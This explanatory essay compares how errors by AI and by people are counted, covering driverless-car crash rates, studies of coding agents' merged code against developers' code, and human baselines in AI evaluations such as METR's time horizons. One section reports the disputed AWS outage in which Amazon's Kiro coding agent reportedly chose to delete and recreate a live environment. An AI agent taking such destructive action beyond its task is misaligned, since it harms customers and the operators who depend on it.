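An injury rate also depends on how many people are in the car. A human-driven car always contains at least one person, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count were empty. Jang looked at several companies' driverless crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, in 44% of those with passengers in it, and in 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven cars. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the software drives better.

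Other features of the records also make driverless cars look worse. In Jang's full set of crashes, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 cases, and only the other vehicle in 159. Companies may tow a car that can't restart its automated driving even when the damage is slight, so a tow doesn't reliably indicate a serious crash.

The companies' written accounts may introduce the opposite bias, because researchers who rely on them could mistake a serious crash for a minor one. Jang used a language model to assess from these accounts whether each crash was worth reporting to the police. The model classified 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had inflated as not worth reporting, because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues got around this omission by checking a separate airbag field.

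A crash rate isn't a rate of driving mistakes either. IIHS thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Its clearest evidence about driving quality may be that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, although this rests on just two crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo operates only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, so its record doesn't show how its cars would do elsewhere.

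### A misjudged rate or a higher standard

News coverage gives people a count of memorable crashes without the miles driven, which can lead them to ignore the mileage when they judge the risk (denominator neglect). Waymo's police-reportable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its mileage more than quadrupled, so its crash rate fell by a third. A newspaper reader could have noticed nearly three times as many crashes while the cars were becoming safer.

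Single incidents can provoke strong public reactions. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests and demands for tighter rules in San Francisco after Waymo cars killed animals. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also warned against overreacting to "a single viral video".

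Protests and surveys about trust, like blame for a workplace mistake, don't show what error rate people have in mind. In early 2025, the motoring association AAA found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Researchers could learn more by asking people how many crashes they think driverless cars have per million miles, before and after a widely reported crash, and separately how many they would accept.

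Suppose one person thinks Waymo has five reportable crashes per million miles and another correctly says 1.3 but wants fewer than 0.4 before allowing the cars on the road. Both oppose driverless cars, but only the first has misjudged the error rate. Better statistics might change the first person's mind but not the second's.

In three studies in their 2021 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attributed very high safety requirements, like the second person's, to algorithm aversion and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Drivers who think they are much safer than others have little reason to hand over to a car that is merely safer than the average driver, even if they know its crash rate exactly. These biases were hard to overcome, and neither depends on how quickly people hear about crashes.

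Some of this confidence may be justified. If everyone drove the same distance and 10% of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other 90% would have a crash rate 44% below average. Using the IIHS figures, their rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, compared with 4.1 for all drivers. A driverless car that was 30% safer than the average human would have a rate of 2.8, which is worse than that of the careful 90%. Waymo's rate of 1.3 would still be 43% lower than theirs.

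Teoh and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to compare driverless cars with people driving at their best, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog (2026) goes further and calls the human record far too low a standard. People can hold that view about what society should tolerate without overestimating any crash rate.

Regulators may also have good reason to act without knowing a crash rate, because a repeated fault is worth fixing whether or not the cars drive worse than people. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the automated-driving company Avride after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths and failed to stop for obstacles. Avride replied that incidents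 were becoming rarer relative to its mileage, and in August it recalled 223 vehicles to fix the software. Without a mileage figure, the 16 crashes can't show whether Avride's cars drove worse than people.

### The suspension of Cruise

The best-known case of a regulator acting after a single crash involves Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country.

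Crash rates from the time were also unfavourable to Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), published five months after the suspension, used companies' mileage and crash reports to regulators. In San Francisco, Cruise had 58.6 crashes per million miles during its driverless pilot and 63.9 after it began full service. Human Uber drivers had 15.5.

The comparison with Uber is distorted by unequal reporting, because Cruise had to report any contact. Waymo is a fairer benchmark, since it filed under the same federal order, and it had 14.1 crashes per million miles in the same city. Multiplying the crash rates by the mileages gives about 44 crashes for Cruise in 0.7 million miles and 14 for Waymo in 1 million. Trivial reports don't seem to explain the gap, because IIHS judged that 35% of Cruise's crashes were worth reporting to the police, compared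 with 18% of Waymo's. However, the two companies may have driven on different streets and at different times of day.

California said it acted because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It didn't base its decision on these rates. NHTSA later penalised Cruise for failing to report the pedestrian crash fully. Misrepresenting safety information would justify action even against a company with a low crash rate, because regulators calculate that rate from the company's own reports.

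## Coding agents and software developers: an employer's choice

Regulators depend on driverless-car companies to report their own crashes, but software projects keep a much fuller record automatically. Version-control systems store every change to the code, with its date and usually its author. Researchers can follow a line of code for months after a developer or an AI coding agent wrote it. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin write and change code from a written instruction, a job employers otherwise pay developers to do. An employer choosing between an agent and a developer needs to know whether the agent's errors show up sooner, and how much the errors found late cost.

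### Errors that tests catch and errors they miss

Agents and developers both submit much of their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a project can accept ("merge") or reject. Many projects automatically build and test the program for each pull request. A misspelled name may stop the build within minutes, and a function that returns the wrong total will fail a test if one checks the total. Tests often miss errors that appear only with unusual input, under heavy traffic or during an attack.

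Failed builds and tests are among the main reasons projects reject agents' pull requests, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Other main reasons are duplicate work and reviewers losing interest, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code was wrong. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 agent pull requests by hand, warns against judging agents by merge and rejection outcomes alone. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent, so an employer who counted every rejection as an error would have counted almost three times as many errors as there were clear failures.

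An agent's early errors may also be easier to see than a developer's. A developer who breaks the build on their own computer can fix it before anyone else knows, while someone watching an agent may see every failed attempt.

But even a simple AI error can go unfixed for weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Intel's librealsense project in which GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. This caused an error when the program ran, and a maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later.

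### How long human-written bugs last

Estimates of how long bugs last vary widely. *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs* (2024) found that bugs usually lasted one or two weeks, although most projects had at least one that lasted more than 100 to 200 days. These are low estimates, because the method can miss versions of a program that contain the bug.

*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a much longer estimate from a 2017 study by Li and Paxson. They calculated the median lifetime of security bugs in each project, and the median of those values was 438 days. The figure was even higher for non-security bugs. The other estimate may be shorter because it comes from collections of bugs that tests can reproduce.

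Some security flaws last for years. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) says that a flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, but that its method probably overstates the time. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) looked at 201 flaws in three cryptographic libraries and found a median of 4.18 years between the version that introduced a flaw and the version that fixed it. That figure may be too low, because it leaves out flaws nobody has found yet.

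Automated testing can shorten these delays. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) covers a service that continuously feeds programs unusual inputs to expose faults. Intermittent bugs still took much longer to find than those that appeared every time.

People wrote most of the code in these studies, because coding agents were rare or didn't exist at the time. If half of a developer's security bugs take more than 438 days to fix, a three-month trial will probably miss most of them.

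### Comparing agents' code with developers' code

Several research teams have compared agents' and developers' code after projects merge it, and they disagree about which is better. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days, using people and a language model to check whether later changes really fixed them. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects. These two teams both found that agents' code needed more fixes.

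Other results are more favourable to agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured how often projects reverted (undid) changes, and the results varied by agent. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. Among 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, those from agents were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible.

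| Study | What it counted | Follow-up | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that needed a fix | 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix | 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted changes, Claude Code | Varied | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted changes, OpenHands | Varied | 1.38% | 1.03% |

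The first two rows help to show whether agents make more errors or their errors are just found sooner. If they were just found sooner, fixes to developers' code would gradually catch up. But in Takerngsaksiri's data, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, for both agents' and developers' code. Xia and Miller found that the gap opened soon after merging and then persisted. They estimated how much more often people or agents corrected agents' code than developers' code, and the estimate did not differ significantly before and after day 21. Earlier discovery therefore doesn't seem to explain why agents' code was fixed more often over the first six months, though it could still matter for bugs that last for years.

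The higher rate of fixes to agents' code doesn't prove that agents make more errors, either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a fix only if it appeared in their dataset. For people, the dataset held about 5,000 merged pull requests made to hundreds of popular projects over six months, which is probably a small sample. People made 89% of the recorded fixes to developers' code but only 27% of those to agents' code, so missing human fixes would make developers look better than they are.

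Agents' code may also get less human review before it is merged. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), people helped review 42% of agents' reviewed pull requests and 47% of developers'. People alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the developers', and AI reviewers took part in the rest. In Xia and Miller's data, the more work a project merged without review, the more later changes agents' code needed relative to developers' code. Some of the errors found after merging may therefore reflect inadequate review as well as poor code.

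### How the method changes the answer

A later change to the code isn't always a correction. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code for at least five months to see how soon people or agents changed them. Agents' lines went unchanged for longer than developers' lines when every pull request counted equally, but there was no significant difference when every line counted equally.

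An example from the paper shows why this choice matters. A project merges 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the other 99 adds ten lines that nobody touches again. The share of new code that was later changed is 91% if measured by lines and 1% if measured by pull requests.

The same researchers then tried 88 combinations of such choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). For agents that developers supervise, mainly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses showed that its code was changed sooner when every line was treated as separate evidence. After allowing for the similarity of lines from the same project, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce. The researchers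 also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depended on which changes were counted as corrections.

Scanning software avoids the problem of late discovery by checking human and AI code immediately. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), AI models wrote simpler code than people but produced more high-risk security flaws. Xia and Miller found 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line in agents' changes as in developers'. But *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found more defects in people's Python code than in two AI models' code, and fewer than in a third model's.

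A scanner finds only the patterns it is built to detect, and many of its warnings are about style or code that is hard to maintain. Liu and colleagues found 484,366 problems in AI-written changes, and 89.3% were of this kind. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. They did not compare AI with human developers, but their result shows that AI's flaws can remain in code too.

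### One company's experience

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share the company labelled AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. The researchers also found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written code was merged.

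That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the company had less chance of noticing a gradual one. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. Much of the AI's code was also less than six months old when the study ended. He and colleagues caution that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, and bugs that take more than a year to surface would not have shown up yet.

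### Developers who overestimated AI's help

Developers can overestimate AI even while watching it make mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of the developers' 246 tasks.

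Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Those figures are out of date. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first experiment finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

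METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful.

Both experiments measured time, not errors, so they can't show whether developers misjudged AI's error rate. But developers in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped overall, even though they could see many of its bad suggestions immediately. This may be because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

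### When an agent's errors surface late

The idea that AI's mistakes show instantly fits a chatbot better than an agent that works unattended for hours. Some developers in METR's second experiment worked on something else while waiting for an agent to finish. An agent that misunderstands the task in its first ten minutes may build on that mistake all afternoon, and the developer may not notice until they read the finished code, or may miss it even then.

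Reading all the code becomes harder as agents produce more of it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with review comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

If people discovered AI's errors later, its reputation would improve even though it would be no more accurate. In the earlier example of an AI system and a worker, if only 20% of the AI's errors were found within a month, instead of 70%, its observed error rate would fall from 2.8% to 0.8%, below the worker's 1.2%.

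### A disputed outage at Amazon

Even when everyone notices a failure at once, they may disagree about who caused it. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage involving Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

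Amazon blamed user error in setting access controls that gave too much freedom. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. By Amazon's account, the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

The argument continued in March. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the problems. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI hadn't caused it.

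Both explanations of the Kiro outage could be partly right, since an agent can make a bad decision that proper access controls would have stopped. For a fair comparison, if the company would blame an engineer who deleted the same system with the same excessive access, it should record an error for the agent too. If it would blame only the access controls, it should not record an error for either the engineer or the agent. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which could catch mistakes by engineers or agents.

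### What late errors cost

An employer should care about the cost of errors as well as their number. A bug that a test catches may take minutes to fix, while one that customers find a year later may require emergency repairs and refunds. In this calculation, an error found early costs 1 and one found late costs 10:

cost per output = error rate × (share found early × 1 + share found late × 10)

For an AI with an error rate of 4% and 70% of its errors found early, errors cost 0.04 × (0.7 + 3), or 0.148 per output. For a worker with an error rate of 6% and 20% found early, the cost is 0.06 × (0.2 + 8), or 0.492. The worker makes 1.5 times as many errors, but the total cost of those errors is more than three times as high.

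If the AI produces five times as much work as one worker, its errors cost 0.74 in total, more than the worker's 0.492. That higher total matters if the employer needs only one worker's output, because the extra work then only adds cost. If all the work is useful, the AI should be compared with five workers, whose errors would cost 2.46.

The shares found early can change the decision, as this table shows for the same error rates.

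| Worker's errors found early | Worker's cost per output | AI's cost if 70% found early | AI's cost if 20% found early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.492 | 0.148 | 0.328 |
| 50% | 0.330 | 0.148 | 0.328 |
| 70% | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.328 |

The AI costs more than the worker only in the bottom row, when people find 70% of the worker's errors early and 20% of the AI's. In the middle row, the two cost almost the same if people find 20% of the AI's errors early.

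Finding errors early can even make the less accurate option cheaper. If the error rates were reversed, the AI would make errors in 6% of its outputs and the worker in 4%. If people still found 70% of the AI's errors early and 20% of the worker's, the AI's errors would cost 0.222 per output and the worker's 0.328. An early count would show errors in 4.2% of the AI's outputs and 0.8% of the worker's, so the AI would look more than five times as error-prone even though its errors would cost about a third less.

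### Adding the cost of checking

These figures leave out wages, software fees and the time people spend looking for errors. People may find 70% of the AI's errors early only because somebody reads every output. If they would otherwise find 20% early, reading lowers the cost of errors from 0.328 to 0.148 per output, a saving of 0.18. If an early error takes an hour to fix, reading is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about 11 minutes per output.

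The same check would save more time on the worker's output. Finding 70% of the worker's errors early instead of 20% would save 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes, per output. In this example, the worker's hidden errors take up more time than the AI's, though a manager who has just seen an AI make an absurd mistake may want to check only the AI.

Checking also gets harder as the AI produces more. If it delivers five times as much work and reviewers stop reading it, the total cost of its errors rises from 0.74 to 1.64. That is still less than the 2.46 for five workers, but a company that budgeted for 0.74 would have underestimated the cost by more than half.

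### Running a fair trial

Because published studies disagree, an employer should test agents and developers on its own work. It can list the tasks in advance and assign each one at random. Listing them first matters because people may withhold tasks once they learn they might have to do them without AI, as happened in METR's second experiment. The same tests and reviewers should be used for both sets of code, preferably without the reviewers knowing who wrote it.

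The employer should also decide beforehand what counts as an error and how to assign blame when several people or tools contributed. It should then check each piece of work for errors over the same length of time, starting on the day of delivery.

Waiting for every bug to surface isn't practical. Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, so a trial with a follow-up of a year or more could produce results for an agent the employer no longer uses. An employer can get an earlier answer by auditing a random sample of the work than by relying on complaints, which come only from people who have noticed something wrong.

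Suppose that after a month the company knows of errors in 28 of the AI's 1,000 outputs and 12 of the developers' 1,000. It thoroughly checks 200 randomly chosen outputs from the rest of each group and finds two more errors by the AI and ten by the developers.

| | AI | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with known errors | 28 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 |
| Errors found in the audit | 2 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
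| Estimated errors among all the other outputs | About 10 | About 49 |
| Estimated true error rate | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The audit reverses the ranking. Its estimates are rough, because it could easily have found one or four AI errors instead of two. Even careful auditors miss some bugs, so the true error rates are probably higher. The company can improve the audit by running the code on unusual inputs as well as reading it, and by recording how serious each error is.

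Finally, the employer should decide in advance what would end the trial. A manager who stops at the first error noticed within a month of delivery is much more likely to reject the AI than the worker, even though the AI is more accurate. At the observed rates of 2.8% and 1.2%, the chance of at least one such error in 50 outputs is 76% for the AI and 45% for the worker.

A better rule is to pause immediately only for serious events, such as deleting customer data or using systems without permission, whether a person or an agent caused them. For everything else, the company could wait until the agent and the developers have both finished 200 tasks and an auditor has checked a sample. It would then keep the agent only if its total cost per useful output, including errors and checking, is lower than the developers'.

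## AI evaluations with human baselines

Researchers also compare AI with people in formal tests, giving both the same tasks and using the people's results as a human baseline. This mostly avoids the timing problem because the researchers mark both sets of answers the same way, usually as soon as they have them. But the baseline can leave out people's failures, and researchers can't count errors that their marking method doesn't detect.

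### What instant marking leaves out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a well-known evaluation with human baselines from METR, the organisation behind the developer-productivity trials. Its 170 tasks range from questions that take people a second or two to projects that take 30 hours. A program scores every answer, so mistakes by people and by AI both count immediately.

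The scoring program can miss faults, just as software tests can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents did substantially worse when researchers judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. People's scores might also fall if their work were judged this way, so the finding doesn't show whether automatic scoring favours AI or humans.

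The choice of tasks probably favours AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that AI has improved in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that works best when a computer can check the answers. This training is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Tests with instant marking also need tasks that are easy to check, so they could make AI look less error-prone than it would be in a job where mistakes take months to surface.

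A high test score doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### How METR uses human attempts

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each model's results:

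chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^*b*)

*b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Models typically succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon. The formula then implies that a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks and about 20% of ten-hour tasks.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR collected more than 800 human attempts, which lasted 2,529 hours in total.

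| Tasks | Human attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps that take up to 30 seconds | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| Longer tasks, from one minute to 30 hours | 558 | 286 (51%) |

The first row shows how often skilled people fail at very simple tasks. In one task, they choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is called "credentials.txt". METR employees with relevant expertise failed 13 of 249 attempts at these tasks, or about 5%. The true figure may be higher, because METR removed tasks that more than one person had failed.

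The second row probably overstates how often people failed. It combines two sets of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues also report the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts at the larger set alone, or 62%. METR excluded some of the other attempts for different reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. In the smaller set, people had no target and tried to get the best score they could in eight hours.

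### Failed attempts and time limits

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. It takes the geometric mean of their times, an average that gives less weight to very long times. Suppose four people try a task. Two succeed, after one hour and four hours, and two give up, after three hours and eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, so METR would rate this as a two-hour task. But the four people worked for 16 hours in total, or eight hours per success.

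Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because they didn't want to rate a task as harder for AI based on problems that don't affect AI. METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. Other contractors lacked the right expertise or may have been bored or interrupted. However, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have failed for reasons that do apply to AI, and that leaving out those failures makes tasks look too short and AI look less capable than it is.

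METR's time-horizon measure treats human and AI failures differently. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of two-hour tasks, but the two-hour figure is based only on the times of people who succeeded. When METR applied the models' method to its human contractors, their time horizon was only about 90 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. METR considers the human figure artificially low because of the way it paid people, so the comparison doesn't show that o3 was better than they were.

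*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the human success rate, even when measured imperfectly, is a better standard for AI than a fixed 50% success rate. If only 40% of skilled people complete a ten-hour task, requiring AI to complete it half the time sets a higher standard than people meet.

Time limits add to the problem. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, so someone who needed 12 hours would probably stop early and count as a failure. The recorded times would then come from the fastest people. Kwa and colleagues say the bias is greatest for long tasks, which often had human success rates below 50%.

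For tasks with a fixed eight-hour limit, METR set the AI's pass mark at the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. If the experts' scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would fail.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The time it took for horizons to double, which measures the speed of AI progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So leaving out human failures seems to distort comparisons between AI and people more than comparisons between older and newer models.

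Another reason the baseline makes tasks look too long is that METR's contractors were new to each project, whereas an employee already knows the company's code. On a handful of real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. If an AI could do that repair, it would be doing an 81-minute task measured by the contractor's time, but a 5-minute task measured by the maintainer's.

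### What METR has changed

METR (2026) announced in January that it had expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new set raised the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of these changes came from the choice of tasks and from random variation between runs.

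In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. By May it was warning that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Human working time is also an uneven guide to how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. METR (2026) has said that accounting for such differences seems unlikely to move its results outside their existing margins of error, which are wide.

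METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

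Tasks like these cover work that a program can't grade, but the scores depend on the opinions of human graders. A result like "none were useful" is easier to interpret if the graders also score designs by people, without knowing who or what produced each one.

### Choosing the people

A claim that AI beats humans depends on which humans took the test. Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists some faults that such reviews have found. Researchers often use small groups of whoever is easy to recruit, give people and AI different questions, or don't say how uncertain the results are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei and colleagues for another problem: companies may say a model scores "above human average" without saying how expert the humans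 were.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think most of it would suit other fields. Companies that follow it should report who the human participants were, how they were recruited and motivated, how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Reports should also include the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty, and how closely human graders agreed.

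STREAM covers only what companies report, so a test that follows it can still be unfair. Its checklist also has no item on how long researchers kept looking for errors. This omission matters little for questions with an answer key, but it would be a serious gap in a standard for ordinary office work.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. People and AI would get the same tasks, instructions and tools, and the results would show the percentage of people the AI outperformed.

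Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the whole world's population. They rate each question by the share of people who could answer it:

difficulty level = −log(share of people who succeed)

With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. The researchers estimate the best base for each ability from test results. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so they use a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. If the model's training data contains mistaken beliefs about people, those beliefs could affect the human baseline.

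A representative sample of adults suits broad claims about human-level AI, but an employer needs a different baseline. A hospital deciding whether to use AI to read X-rays should compare it with the radiologists who would otherwise read them, since nearly all other adults would do badly.

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare AI with the average person or the best one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 experts on how well they planned experiments in AI research. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard, because if three equally skilled experts attempted a task, a fourth of the same skill would beat the best of them only a quarter of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still exceeded it, reaching a given score with less than half the computing time on average, although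 the 95% interval was wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient).

### Graders who know whose work it is

In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare AI's work with that of professionals without knowing which is which. This blind grading prevents beliefs about the source from influencing the result. Such beliefs influenced Greek teachers, who were more tolerant of harsh marks that they thought came from an algorithm.

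Asking graders which of two pieces of work they prefer doesn't measure how often the AI or the human makes errors. An AI might write the better report in 90 of 100 comparisons but invent an important figure in the other ten, and an employer might reject it because of those ten. Graders should therefore also record the errors in each piece of work. Even then, careful experts will miss errors that only become apparent after they grade.

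Jaffe and Sherburn used blinding in another way. The experts and the AI models described their experiments to an AI coding agent, which ran them without being told whether the instructions came from a person or a model. This made the agent less likely to help one side more than the other.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the need for blinding. In 2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

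The models behaved differently when they had to bet on either a human expert or an algorithm. Each model saw ten past predictions by each, along with the correct answers. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose correctly would bet on the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. This preference disappeared when the researchers described both predictors as algorithms, so the label seems to have caused it.

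Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models. This time the models tended to rate the algorithm above the human, although the average difference was small. They were much better at betting on the more accurate predictor, and any remaining preference for the algorithm was no longer clearly statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The models in these experiments chose between predictors and did not grade finished work, so the size of the bias may not carry over to grading. The direction of the bias also changed between generations of models, so correcting for the bias of a 2024 model could make the results of a 2026 model less fair. It is safer to hide from both human and AI graders whether a person or an AI did the work, and to check a sample of the AI grader's decisions against human decisions.

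### A fair comparison, step by step

Before designing a test, the evaluator should decide what would replace the current way of working. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that testing AI alone against people alone answers only one question, and argue that researchers should also test people working with AI. If an employee will check everything the AI writes, the fair comparison is between the checked output and the work the company produces now, after any checks that work already gets.

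The evaluator then collects a random sample of real tasks and gives the same ones to the AI and to people who would normally do them. Both should have the same instructions and background information. If people are allowed to use AI tools, the baseline measures people with AI, which is reasonable if that is how they normally work. METR's baseline is inconsistent because people could use AI on the eight-hour tasks but not on most of the others.

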